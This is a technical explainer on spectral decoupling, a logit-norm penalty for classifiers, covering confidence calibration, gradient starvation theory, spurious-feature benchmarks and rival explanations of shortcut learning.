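# Spectral decoupling, and whether the size of a network's logits measures its confidence

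## Logits, confidence and spurious features

Spectral decoupling is a method for training neural network classifiers. It adds a penalty on the squared size of the network's raw outputs, called logits, to the usual training objective. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Gradient Starvation* to address a common failure. Networks often learn whichever feature of the training data is easiest to pick up and neglect others that also predict the answer. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail on a cow on a beach. The usual explanation of why the penalty might help assumes that a large logit means the network is confident.

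### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it into the probability of the positive class. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05.

With three or more classes, the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, the logits (2, 1, −1) have exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

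The network predicts the class with the largest logit. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses "confidence" to mean the probability the network gives to that class, which is 0.705 in the example. Much of the literature calls this number the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. For a single logit of −3, the prediction is the negative class and the confidence is 0.95.

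The "size" of a network's logits can mean the logit norm or the signed logit. The logit norm is the Euclidean length of the logit vector for one input. For three logits with magnitudes 2, 1 and 1, it is √(4 + 1 + 1), or about 2.45, and for a single logit it is the absolute value. The signed logit also requires the correct label. In a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1, it is the label times the logit, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A logit of −3 has norm 3 whichever label is correct, but its signed logit is 3 if the label is −1 and −3 if the label is +1.

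Doubling the three logits to (4, 2, −2) doubles the norm and raises the confidence from 0.705 to 0.879, without changing the predicted class. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove that multiplying any logit vector by a constant above 1 leaves the prediction unchanged and never lowers its softmax confidence. This result does not extend to comparisons between vectors that point in different directions.

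### Three jobs for a confidence score

People want at least three different things from a confidence score, and a score can be good at one and useless at another.

One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. Guo and colleagues put it this way: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The common measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Here is an invented example with 200 predictions:

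| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is (40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0 + 100 × 0.10)/200 = 0.06. The gaps are absolute values, so underconfidence in the lowest bin doesn't cancel overconfidence in the highest.

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number T, fitted on held-out data after training. Dividing (4, 2, −2) by T = 2 undoes the doubling above and returns the confidence to 0.705. The predictions don't change, so neither does accuracy. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

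Confidence values are also used to rank a model's answers. In selective classification, a model may abstain on its least confident inputs and leave them to, for example, a human specialist. Coverage is the share of inputs it still answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, give the example of an image classifier that reaches a 2% error rate if it answers only its most confident 61.9% of inputs. For this purpose, the confidence values can be inaccurate as probabilities as long as right answers score above wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the values do this. It equals the probability that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

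A model can do well on calibration and badly on ranking, or the reverse. If its confidence is 0.7 on every input and it is right 70% of the time, it has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but its confidence doesn't help in deciding when to abstain. A model that is right half the time, with confidence 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong, has an AUROC of 1 but an ECE close to 0.5.

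Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling inputs like the training data from inputs of some other kind. A digit classifier has no right answer to give for a photograph of a shoe, so good calibration on digits guarantees nothing about its confidence on such an input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used MSP as a baseline score both for this task and for catching ordinary mistakes, but warned that softmax probability is "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation". AUROC can also measure OOD detection, with familiar and foreign inputs replacing right and wrong answers. Another common measure, FPR95, is the share of foreign inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Wei and colleagues give an example where confidence fails to separate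 the two kinds of input. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a CIFAR-10 test image and an image from a dataset of house numbers.

People conflate these tasks because, if softmax outputs were the true probabilities, calibration would be perfect and, as Cattelan and Silva point out, MSP would be the best possible score for deciding when to abstain. Real networks don't output the true probabilities, and Cattelan and Silva note that the three tasks are generally not aligned. Tuning a model for calibration can make its selective classification worse.

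### Why cross-entropy keeps enlarging logits

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. With two classes and a signed logit m, it is log(1 + e^(−m)). The last column below gives the slope, the rate at which the loss falls as m increases.

| Signed logit | Probability of true class | Loss | Slope |
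|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0181 | 0.0180 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.000335 | 0.000335 |

All three rows describe a correct prediction, and moving from one row to the next lowers the loss without changing the answer. The loss is above zero at every finite logit, so it can always fall further. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the loss in the same form for any number of classes. Their m is the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the other logits.

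Misclassified examples limit the growth of logits, because the loss on a mistake rises with the size of the logit. Changing a signed logit from −2 to −4, for example, raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. If many training inputs look identical, and three quarters of them are labelled +1 and the rest −1, their average loss is lowest when the network gives +1 a probability of 0.75, which is a logit of log 3, or about 1.10. A larger logit would increase the total loss on the minority by more than it reduced the total loss on the majority. So cross-entropy does not favour large logits as such, and with unlimited data it would favour true probabilities. But when a network can fit every example in a finite training set, as large networks often can, no mistakes remain to limit the logits.

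Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this result for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If a linear classifier can separate the data without error, then under gradient descent with a small enough step size, the weights and every signed logit grow without limit. The growth is slow because the slopes in the table shrink. It is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles the logits.

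Deep networks behave much the same way in experiments. Their logits can easily grow, since doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every logit. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) kept training small networks, mostly on modular arithmetic, after they reached 100% training accuracy. The updates then closely matched the direction that only scales up the logits, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would be perfect alignment). Wei and colleagues found that the average logit norm of a network trained on CIFAR-10 rose during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images of house numbers, which it had never trained on.

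Logits stop growing when training ends, if not before. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can stop them earlier. In a small network learning addition modulo 31, Barron and colleagues found that the margin levelled off with weight decay and kept rising without it. At the default setting of a popular optimiser, the margin is predicted to level off at about 18.4, which leaves all the wrong answers with a combined probability of roughly one in a hundred million. Most real classification problems justify far less certainty, but the excess need not reduce accuracy. In one CIFAR-100 run by Guo and colleagues, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

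Two copies of a network can make identical predictions but have very different logits because one trained longer or with less weight decay.

### Core and spurious features

A network can also fit its training data by using spurious features, which predict the label only in that data, instead of core features, which predict it wherever people use the model. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) mention a dataset of sentence pairs in which words like "never" appear disproportionately in contradictory pairs because of how crowdworkers wrote them. A network can score well on this dataset by detecting "never", without comparing the sentences.

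*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to two informative coordinates plus noise. The core coordinate follows the label in both training and test data. The spurious coordinate follows an attribute that matches the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time at test. The spurious coordinate is also five times larger, so a small weight on it changes the logit a lot. A classifier that relies on it does well in training but poorly at test, where the attribute no longer predicts the label.

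Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does little to stop a network from relying on spurious features. It chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples, and this average can be low even when the network performs very badly on a small group. Researchers therefore split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group.

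Three image benchmarks come up again and again in this literature:

- **Colored MNIST.** Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built it from handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a random quarter of the labels flipped, and every image is red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images, whereas digit shape alone can never give more than 75% accuracy.
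- **CelebA hair colour.** The task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious attribute. Of 162,770 training images, only 1,387 show blond men.
- **Waterbirds.** Sagawa and colleagues pasted cut-out photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The set has 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56.

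Average accuracy can be misleading. On Waterbirds, for example, a classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right but misclassify every waterbird on land.

Many remedies need someone to identify and label the spurious attribute beforehand. The training objective of spectral decoupling needs no such labels, because the penalty acts on the logits alone. How does penalising logits affect a network's outputs, its weights, and its reliance on features like colour or background? And what does the size of a logit measure? It might reflect how likely the network is to be right, how heavily the network relies on an easy feature, or mostly how long it was trained.

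## Gradient starvation: how one learned feature holds back another

Spectral decoupling grew out of a theory of why networks neglect useful features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a study of how fast networks learn, introduced the idea. In it, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues considered a class in which every example contains one feature and only a share f also contains a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class when it is present. They showed that gradient descent still learns the rarer feature badly and named the effect gradient starvation.

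Gradient starvation happens because the slope of cross-entropy shrinks as the signed logit grows. When an example contains both features, the frequent one has already raised the total logit, so both receive a smaller gradient. Under the paper's assumptions, the rare feature on its own produces at most f times the logit that the frequent feature produces, where f is the fraction of examples that contain the rare feature. Suppose training stops once the network gives the class a probability of 99.99%, which is a logit of 9.21. If a tenth of the examples contain the rare feature, that feature alone produces a logit of at most 0.92, or a probability of 72%. If one in a hundred contain it, the limit is 52%.

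The assumptions are strong. For example, the hidden units must start out sorted by class. So Tachet des Combes and colleagues also ran a test on photographs. They brightened every dog picture, darkened every cat picture, and trained an ordinary deep network on the result. It correctly classified 100% of test images altered the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than chance. The training images still showed whiskers and the animals' outlines, but the network had not learned to use them.

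### The two-moons example

*Gradient Starvation* moves from rare features to weak ones, starting with a two-dimensional example. The data are points in a plane that form two crescents, one for each class. In one version, no straight line separates the crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, the crescents are slightly further apart, so a straight line just fits between them, with a margin of 0.1. The same network then separates the classes using only the horizontal coordinate.

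The network's training loss is close to zero, but its decision boundary runs very near the training points, so a small disturbance can push a point across it. The network can also be very confident about points unlike those in either crescent.

Pezeshki and colleagues tried the usual remedies on the second version. They trained for longer, used weight decay, and added dropout (which switches off random units during training) and batch normalisation (which rescales the activations inside the network). They also switched to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and changed the architecture and the coordinate system. None of these changes gave the network a curved boundary, but the logit penalty did.

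The explanation is the same as in 2018. Once the horizontal feature gives an example a large signed logit, that example contributes almost no gradient to the weights that could have learned the vertical feature. In the first version, the network misclassifies some points until it uses the vertical axis, so those points keep contributing gradient to these weights.

Starvation can be useful when the dominant feature also predicts the label in new data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that might be noise. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that this is part of why large networks generalise well. They illustrate the harmful case with a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can get every position in the book right by reading the arrows. The problem is that training then does nothing to make it learn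 chess as well, even though the book contains everything it would need.

### Feature strength and feature response

*Gradient Starvation* models this mathematically by replacing the network with a linear approximation. A very wide network needs only tiny changes to each weight to fit its training data, and in the limit of infinite width its logits become a linear function of those changes. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Let φᵢ be the vector of derivatives of example i's logit with respect to every weight at the start of training, and let θ be the change in the weights since then. The change in the logit is the inner product of φᵢ and θ. The φᵢ stay fixed, so training can only reweight what the network already computes at initialisation.

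Now stack the φᵢ as the rows of a matrix, multiply each row by its label (+1 or −1), and take the singular value decomposition U S Vᵀ, which splits any matrix into perpendicular directions and their sizes. The three parts have these meanings:

- Row j of Vᵀ is feature j, a direction in the space of weights.
- The singular value sⱼ is the strength of feature j. It grows with the size of the feature and with the number of examples that contain it. Other things equal, a feature that occurs in four times as many examples is twice as strong.
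- Column j of U lists how much of the feature each example carries. An entry is positive if the feature points towards the correct label of that example.

The network's response to feature j, written zⱼ, is the sum of all examples' signed logits, weighted by column j of U. A feature's strength depends on the data and the untrained network, while its response describes how the trained network uses it. Starvation concerns how one feature's response depends on another feature's strength.

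### The error signal that links the features

Cross-entropy is awkward to solve directly, so the derivation introduces one extra variable per training example. For an example with signed logit m, the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) equals the largest value that

H(α) − αm

can take for α between 0 and 1, where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α). Each value of α corresponds to one tangent line of the loss curve, and a convex curve is the upper edge of its tangent lines. The α that gives the maximum is 1/(1 + e^m), which is both the probability the network gives to the wrong class and the slope of the loss at m. So α is the example's remaining error signal. It is 0.5 for an example the network knows nothing about and close to 0 for an example it has fitted well.

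Next, add weight decay as a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² and solve for the weights while holding every α fixed. The answer is

θ = (1/λ) × (the sum over examples of αᵢ yᵢ φᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label. The weights are a sum of the training examples, each counted in proportion to its remaining error. Substituting this back removes θ and leaves a problem in the α's alone. Gradient ascent on that problem, with learning rate η, gives the central equation of the paper:

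dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) α U S² Uᵀ ]

Here α is a row with one entry per example. The first term in the brackets is the signed logit that corresponds to the current α. The second is the signed logit that weights built from the current α would produce. Training ends when the two are equal.

The matrix U S² Uᵀ couples the examples. Its entry in row i and column k gives how strongly the error on example k affects the logit of example i. If two examples share a strong feature, this entry is large. The error on one then builds up weights that also raise the logit of the other, whose error signal falls before any second feature has contributed. The off-diagonal entries are zero when all features are equally strong or when every feature belongs to a single example, and the errors then settle independently.

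At the end of training, the response to feature j is

zⱼ* = (sⱼ²/λ) × (the sum over examples of Uᵢⱼ αᵢ*),

with stars for final values. The strength of feature 1 does not appear in the formula for z₂*, so a change in that strength can affect z₂* only by changing the error signals. *Gradient Starvation* defines its central term on this basis. Feature i starves feature j if zⱼ* falls as sᵢ² rises, that is, if dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0.

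The main result, Theorem 2, concerns two features with s₁ greater than s₂. Each feature belongs almost entirely to one example (or block of examples), with a small overlap δ. In this case dz₂*/d(s₁²) is negative, so strengthening the first feature reduces the response to the second, and the stronger feature starves the weaker one. The proof replaces log(1 − α) with −α, which is accurate when the errors are small, and solves the case without overlap exactly. It then adds the overlap as a small correction and differentiates. The derivative is proportional to −δ, so it is negative only if δ is positive. A positive δ means that the stronger feature points towards the correct label in both examples. If it pointed the wrong way in one of them, strengthening it would increase the response to the other feature.

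### A case with two examples

The paper illustrates the theorem with two training examples. Feature 1 has weights 0.8 and 0.6 in them, so it supports the correct label in both. Feature 2 has weights −0.6 and 0.8, so it works against the first example and for the second. The strength of feature 2 stays at 2 while the strength of feature 1 rises from 2 to 6. With λ = 1, solving the exact equation (without the approximation in the proof) gives these values:

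| s₁ | Coupling between the examples | α₁ | α₂ | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 1.46 | 0.209 |
| 4 | 5.76 | 0.110 | 0.141 | 2.76 | 0.188 |
| 6 | 15.36 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 3.62 | 0.155 |

In the first row the strengths are equal and the coupling is zero. The response to feature 2 is 4 × (0.8 × 0.261 − 0.6 × 0.261), or 0.209. As feature 1 gets stronger, it reduces the error on both examples, which leaves less error for feature 2 to reduce. The response to feature 2 therefore falls by about a quarter, even though feature 2 itself hasn't changed.

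That effect is much milder than the word "starvation" suggests. Most of the change in the network's behaviour comes from its growing response to feature 1. In the second example, which feature 2 helps, feature 2's share of the signed logit falls from 16% in the first row to 5% in the last, mainly because the total more than doubles.

The theorem covers only small overlaps, but the effect also occurs in this case, where the overlap is 0.6.

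Starvation in the formal sense does not occur if the network instead minimises half the squared distance between each signed logit and 1, with the same weight decay. The response to feature j is then the sum of column j of U, multiplied by sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ), which does not depend on any other feature's strength. For feature 2 this is 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.16, whatever the value of s₁. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that this lack of starvation is why some networks trained with squared error have turned out more robust.

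### How far the theory reaches

The theorem describes a very different situation from a network that learns to rely on backgrounds instead of birds. In the theorem, a feature belongs almost entirely to one example or block, whereas a watery background appears in thousands of images. Pezeshki and colleagues say that the same reasoning extends to more features taken in pairs, but the proof covers only two.

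The theory also uses "feature" in a narrower sense than usual. The columns of U are perpendicular, so two features that occur in all the same examples can't both point towards the correct label in every one of them. If colour and shape each predicted every label perfectly, the strongest direction would be a blend of the two, and the theory would not treat them as competitors.

Real networks also change their features as they train, whereas the NTK regime assumes that features stay fixed. *Gradient Starvation* replies that it is common practice to analyse a simplified setting and then test in ordinary ones, and that all of its experiments use ordinary networks whose features do change. This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives less support to the mechanism, because the experiments mostly measure whether the logit penalty improves accuracy or robustness. Theories other than starvation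 also predict that improvement.

The verbal explanation describes the course of training, in which the network learns one feature first and the gradient for the other then shrinks, but the theorem compares the end points of training on different datasets. The equation for α does describe a path, but not the one that gradient descent on the weights takes. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that the two paths can differ and rely only on both ending at the same solution, as happens in the two-example case. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) draw on the theory in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, but point out that it does not explicitly show gradients shrinking over the course of training.

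### Other explanations of the same bias

The most direct challenge comes from Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They built a task with a stable feature that always equals the label, a shortcut that is ten times larger but agrees with the label only 90% of the time in training, and 298 noise inputs. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy, with a loss of around 10^(−9). On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

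Puli and colleagues blame the max-margin bias of cross-entropy. On separable data, gradient descent moves towards the classifier that gives every example a signed logit of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut is enough to produce a signed logit of 1 wherever the shortcut is right, while the stable feature needs a weight of 1. The shortcut is wrong on about a hundred examples. Their error signal stays large at first and could have increased the weight on the stable feature, but the model mostly used the noise to memorise them.

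The starvation proof assumes nearly separate features. This task doesn't have them, yet the logit penalty still works, so Puli and colleagues conclude that the theory can't explain the penalty's success. They argue instead that the penalty encourages equal signed logits across examples, which only the stable feature can provide in this task. Their result shows that the penalty can help even when the proof's premises don't hold. Starvation may still occur in the task, though, because its definition doesn't depend on those premises.

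The two accounts are closer than the dispute makes them look. The end point in the starvation theory is the minimum of cross-entropy plus weight decay, and for separable data its direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier as the weight decay shrinks to zero. Holstege and colleagues use this link to explain, without any α's, the preference for strong features in linear classifiers. In the notation above, weight decay adds a penalty of zⱼ²/sⱼ² for a response of zⱼ, so the penalty for the same response is nine times smaller on a feature of strength 6 than on one of strength 2. Holstege and colleagues show that the preference holds both with a fixed amount of weight decay and in the max-margin limit.

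If strong features win partly because they are easier to use, networks should also favour them under squared error, where gradient starvation in the formal sense does not occur. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) prove this for linear networks and data that form clusters. Features that correspond to large clusters have larger eigenvalues, which are squared strengths in the terms used here. The network learns these features faster, and they keep more influence after training. For example, suppose two clusters lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, one with 45% of the data and the other with 5%. If the average variance within clusters is 0.1, their formula gives the large cluster's direction a weight of 0.82 and the small one's 0.33. With no variance within the clusters, both weights would be 1, so the imbalance in this setting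 comes from the spread within clusters.

They find that the preference can also persist under a strong logit penalty, and conclude that max-margin bias can't be the only cause of reliance on shortcuts. By the same reasoning, gradient starvation can't be the only cause either. Their result is limited because the proofs cover linear networks, and because a cluster's distance from the origin can have opposite effects on learning speed and final influence. But the pattern also appeared in a ResNet-18, a larger network that is a standard image classifier. When it was trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, the strongest NTK directions matched the shortcut labels better than the true ones.

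The best evidence that features compete in practice comes from removing one. Şirin and colleagues studied images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. Networks trained on these images relied heavily on a few low-frequency components, which are gradual changes in brightness caused by things like shading. The researchers then deleted those components from both the training and test images. On a ground-terrain task, deleting only the lowest-frequency component raised a ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over six training configurations, from 69.0% to 76.0%.

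Şirin and colleagues interpret this as starvation, since the finer details became useful once the competing feature was gone. The result is close to the reverse of the formal definition, with a weaker feature 1 and a larger response to feature 2. But they didn't measure the gradients, and deleting a misleading signal could help a network for simpler reasons. They also describe a rival explanation from Chiang and colleagues (2023), who found that training methods without gradients favour simple solutions too. If the bias appears without gradients, starvation can't fully explain it. On that view, training favours simple solutions because they take up far more of the space of possible weights, by about six orders of magnitude in one small example.

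Among gradient-based methods, the choice of optimiser can matter. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, a simplified model of the Muon optimiser. In two-layer linear networks with squared error and small initial weights, ordinary gradient descent learns the principal components one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while spectral gradient descent learns them all simultaneously and at the same speed. Learning strong features first is therefore partly a property of the training algorithm. This doesn't contradict Adam's failure on the two moons, because the result concerns the order of learning and doesn't involve cross-entropy.

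*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression and doesn't consider gradients. The goal is to minimize the combined length of a description of the model and a description of the data given the model. A simple shortcut has a short description but leaves some labels to explain separately, and the description of those exceptions gets longer as the dataset grows. More data can therefore make a network stop relying on a trivial shortcut. With less data, the network may never learn complex cues, which helps if those cues are unreliable. In experiments on partly synthetic data, networks moved between features in the same order as an ideal compressor. On this account, a network may ignore a harder feature because the training set is too small to justify the extra complexity, whatever happens to the gradients during training.

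## The logit penalty and what it does to a model's outputs

Spectral decoupling (SD) keeps cross-entropy but replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the logits. Write ŷᵢ for the single logit of training example i and uᵢ = yᵢŷᵢ for its signed logit. The loss in *Gradient Starvation* is then

L = Σᵢ [ log(1 + e^(−uᵢ)) + (λ/2) ŷᵢ² ]

The label is +1 or −1, so ŷᵢ² = uᵢ² and the loss depends only on the signed logits. With several classes, the penalty applies to the squared logit norm. In code, the method adds one line to an ordinary training loop:

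```
for inputs, labels in batches:
    logits = net(inputs)                        # one row per example
    loss = cross_entropy(logits, labels)        # mean over the batch
    sq_norm = (logits ** 2).sum(dim=1).mean()   # mean squared logit norm
    (loss + lam / 2 * sq_norm).backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

Published values of λ are hard to compare because papers scale the penalty differently. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) average the squared logits over classes as well as examples, which divides the penalty by the number of classes. Puli and colleagues leave out the factor of one half.

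The formula also has a second origin, unrelated to starvation. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues test it under the name "logit penalty" in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). They credit it to Dauphin and Cubuk, who had found that it improved accuracy about as much as dropout. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the penalty raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%.

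### How the coupling cancels

Under weight decay, the matrix U S² Uᵀ links the error signals α of different training examples. The logit penalty removes that matrix in three steps.

The penalty can be written in terms of features. The signed logits are U S Vᵀθ, and multiplying by U doesn't change a vector's length, so the sum of squared logits is ‖S Vᵀθ‖². Weight decay penalizes a unit of weight equally on every feature, whereas the logit penalty scales with the feature's squared strength.

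Next, hold every α fixed and solve for the weights, as before. With α written as a column, the two penalties give

weight decay: θ = (1/λ) V S Uᵀα

logit penalty: θ = (1/λ) V S⁻¹ Uᵀα

Finally, multiply by U S Vᵀ to get the signed logits these weights produce. Under the logit penalty, S and S⁻¹ cancel, then U and Uᵀ cancel, and only α/λ is left. The equation for the error signals becomes

dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ ]

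Each αᵢ now evolves without reference to any other.

*Gradient Starvation* says that this holds for any initial coupling, without simplifying assumptions. But it holds only if U Uᵀ is the identity, which requires as many features of nonzero strength as training examples. The model can then give the examples any combination of logits. A linear model with 300 inputs and 1,000 examples, like the one in Puli and colleagues' task, can't do this, so its examples stay coupled.

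The derivation also assumes that the logit penalty replaces weight decay. Pohjonen and colleagues switched weight decay off in their prostate cancer networks, but Puli and colleagues kept it. If weight decay of strength μ remains, the matrix in the second term becomes U D Uᵀ, where D is diagonal with entries sⱼ²/(λsⱼ² + μ). The entries are close to 1/λ for features whose squared strength is well above μ/λ, but smaller for weaker features, which are still at a disadvantage.

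Despite the name, what the penalty decouples is training examples. The consequence for features follows in one more line. The response to feature j is the sum of the signed logits weighted by column j of U, and (as shown below) all signed logits end at the same value u*. So

zⱼ* = u* × (the sum of column j of U)

This expression does not contain the strength of any feature, including feature j. In the two-example case from the previous section, the response to feature 2 under weight decay fell from 0.209 to 0.155 as the strength of feature 1 rose from 2 to 6. Under the logit penalty with λ = 0.1, the responses are 2.29 and 0.33 regardless of the strengths.

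That is a ratio of seven to one, so the features are far from balanced. Weight decay gives the same ratio when the two features are equally strong. The penalty removes the advantage of being strong, but feature 2 still gets a small response because it supports one label and opposes the other. The penalty also removes the disadvantage of being faint, even for a feature that is only noise.

### The same logit for every example

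Because the examples are independent, it is enough to minimise the loss on one of them, log(1 + e^(−u)) + (λ/2)u². Setting the derivative to zero gives

1/(1 + e^u) = λu

For positive u, the left side falls from one half towards zero and the right side rises from zero, so they are equal at exactly one value of u. Every training example therefore ends with the same signed logit. The left side is also the probability the model gives the wrong class, so its confidence at the optimum is 1 − λu.

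| λ | Signed logit u | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The penalty thus sets the network's confidence on training examples regardless of the true probability. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, as in Colored MNIST, and the network is large enough to memorise them, then with λ = 0.01 it assigns a probability of 0.966 to every recorded label, including the wrong ones. If the inputs are identical, so the network can't memorise the exceptions, the penalty lowers its confidence from the correct 0.75 to 0.74 with λ = 0.01 and to 0.68 with λ = 0.1.

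With softmax, the optimum has a high logit for the true class and equal, lower logits for the rest. The confidence at this optimum also depends on the number of classes. For λ = 0.01 on the squared norm of the logits, it is 0.980 with two classes, 0.953 with ten and 0.908 with a thousand.

### When the logits can only cluster

Many models can't place every example exactly at the optimum. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) analyze this case for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. They weight cross-entropy by 1 − a and a penalty on the logit by a. The penalty can be any convex function that is symmetric about zero. For the squared logit, this corresponds to λ = 2a/(1 − a).

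Under any such penalty, the loss on one example is lowest at a single finite signed logit, which becomes the target. Training pulls the signed logits as close to this target as it can, whereas unpenalised training on separable data keeps increasing them. With several classes, the targets are the corners of a symmetric simplex, one for each class. In a simulation with Gaussian data, the training examples clustered closely around the target and the test examples more loosely, so the confidence set by the penalty doesn't carry over exactly to new data.

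The direction of the weight vector determines how tight the cluster is relative to its distance from zero, and the vector's length determines that distance. For Gaussian data, or when the loss on each example is quadratic, Beck and colleagues prove that the best direction minimises the ratio of the signed logits' standard deviation to their mean. This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant. Without an intercept, accuracy depends only on direction, so the strength of the penalty should have a large effect on the size of the logits and little effect on accuracy. They checked this by training a linear classifier on the frozen features of a ResNet-18 to tell aeroplanes from cats. Accuracy jumped when they introduced the penalty and levelled off as they increased it.

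Clustering can also determine which feature a model uses. In one of the paper's settings, a single coordinate has the same size in every example and always matches the label, while all the others are noise. If there are more examples than coordinates, a model that puts every signed logit on the target must use that coordinate alone, and its test accuracy is 100%. Ordinary training needs more than twice as many examples as coordinates to reach that accuracy.

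In the shortcut task of Puli and colleagues, too, a linear classifier with equal signed logits must use only the stable feature, but their proof assumes fewer input dimensions than training examples. With more dimensions than examples, the classifier can also use noise to equalize the logits, so equal logits no longer guarantee that it uses only the stable feature.

Both guarantees hold only if the model cannot fit every example freely, a case the decoupling derivation does not cover. When the α's evolve independently, the model can also reach the common target by memorising, so equal logits don't guarantee that a very large network ignores a shortcut.

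The clustering results cover linear classifiers, and Beck and colleagues leave open what happens when a network learns its features at the same time.

### Two ways to lower the loss

*Gradient Starvation* offers an intuition for the penalty. Partway through training, the network can lower the loss on an example by relying more on a feature it has already learned from other examples, or by learning a new one. The penalty should favour learning the new feature, because relying more on the old one makes the network overconfident on the other examples that contain it.

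Suppose λ is 0.01 and a learned feature has brought most examples to the optimal signed logit of 3.36. One example contains only a fifth as much of this feature, so its signed logit is 0.67. To raise it to 3.36 with the same feature, the network would have to multiply the feature's weight by five, which would push the other examples to 16.8. Under cross-entropy alone, this change lowers the loss on every example. With the penalty, it raises the loss on each of the others from 0.09 to 1.41. Using a new feature that occurs only in the weak example would leave the other logits unchanged.

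The derivation supports this part of the intuition. If a feature is unevenly distributed across examples, increasing its weight can't bring every example to the same logit, so using other features can help.

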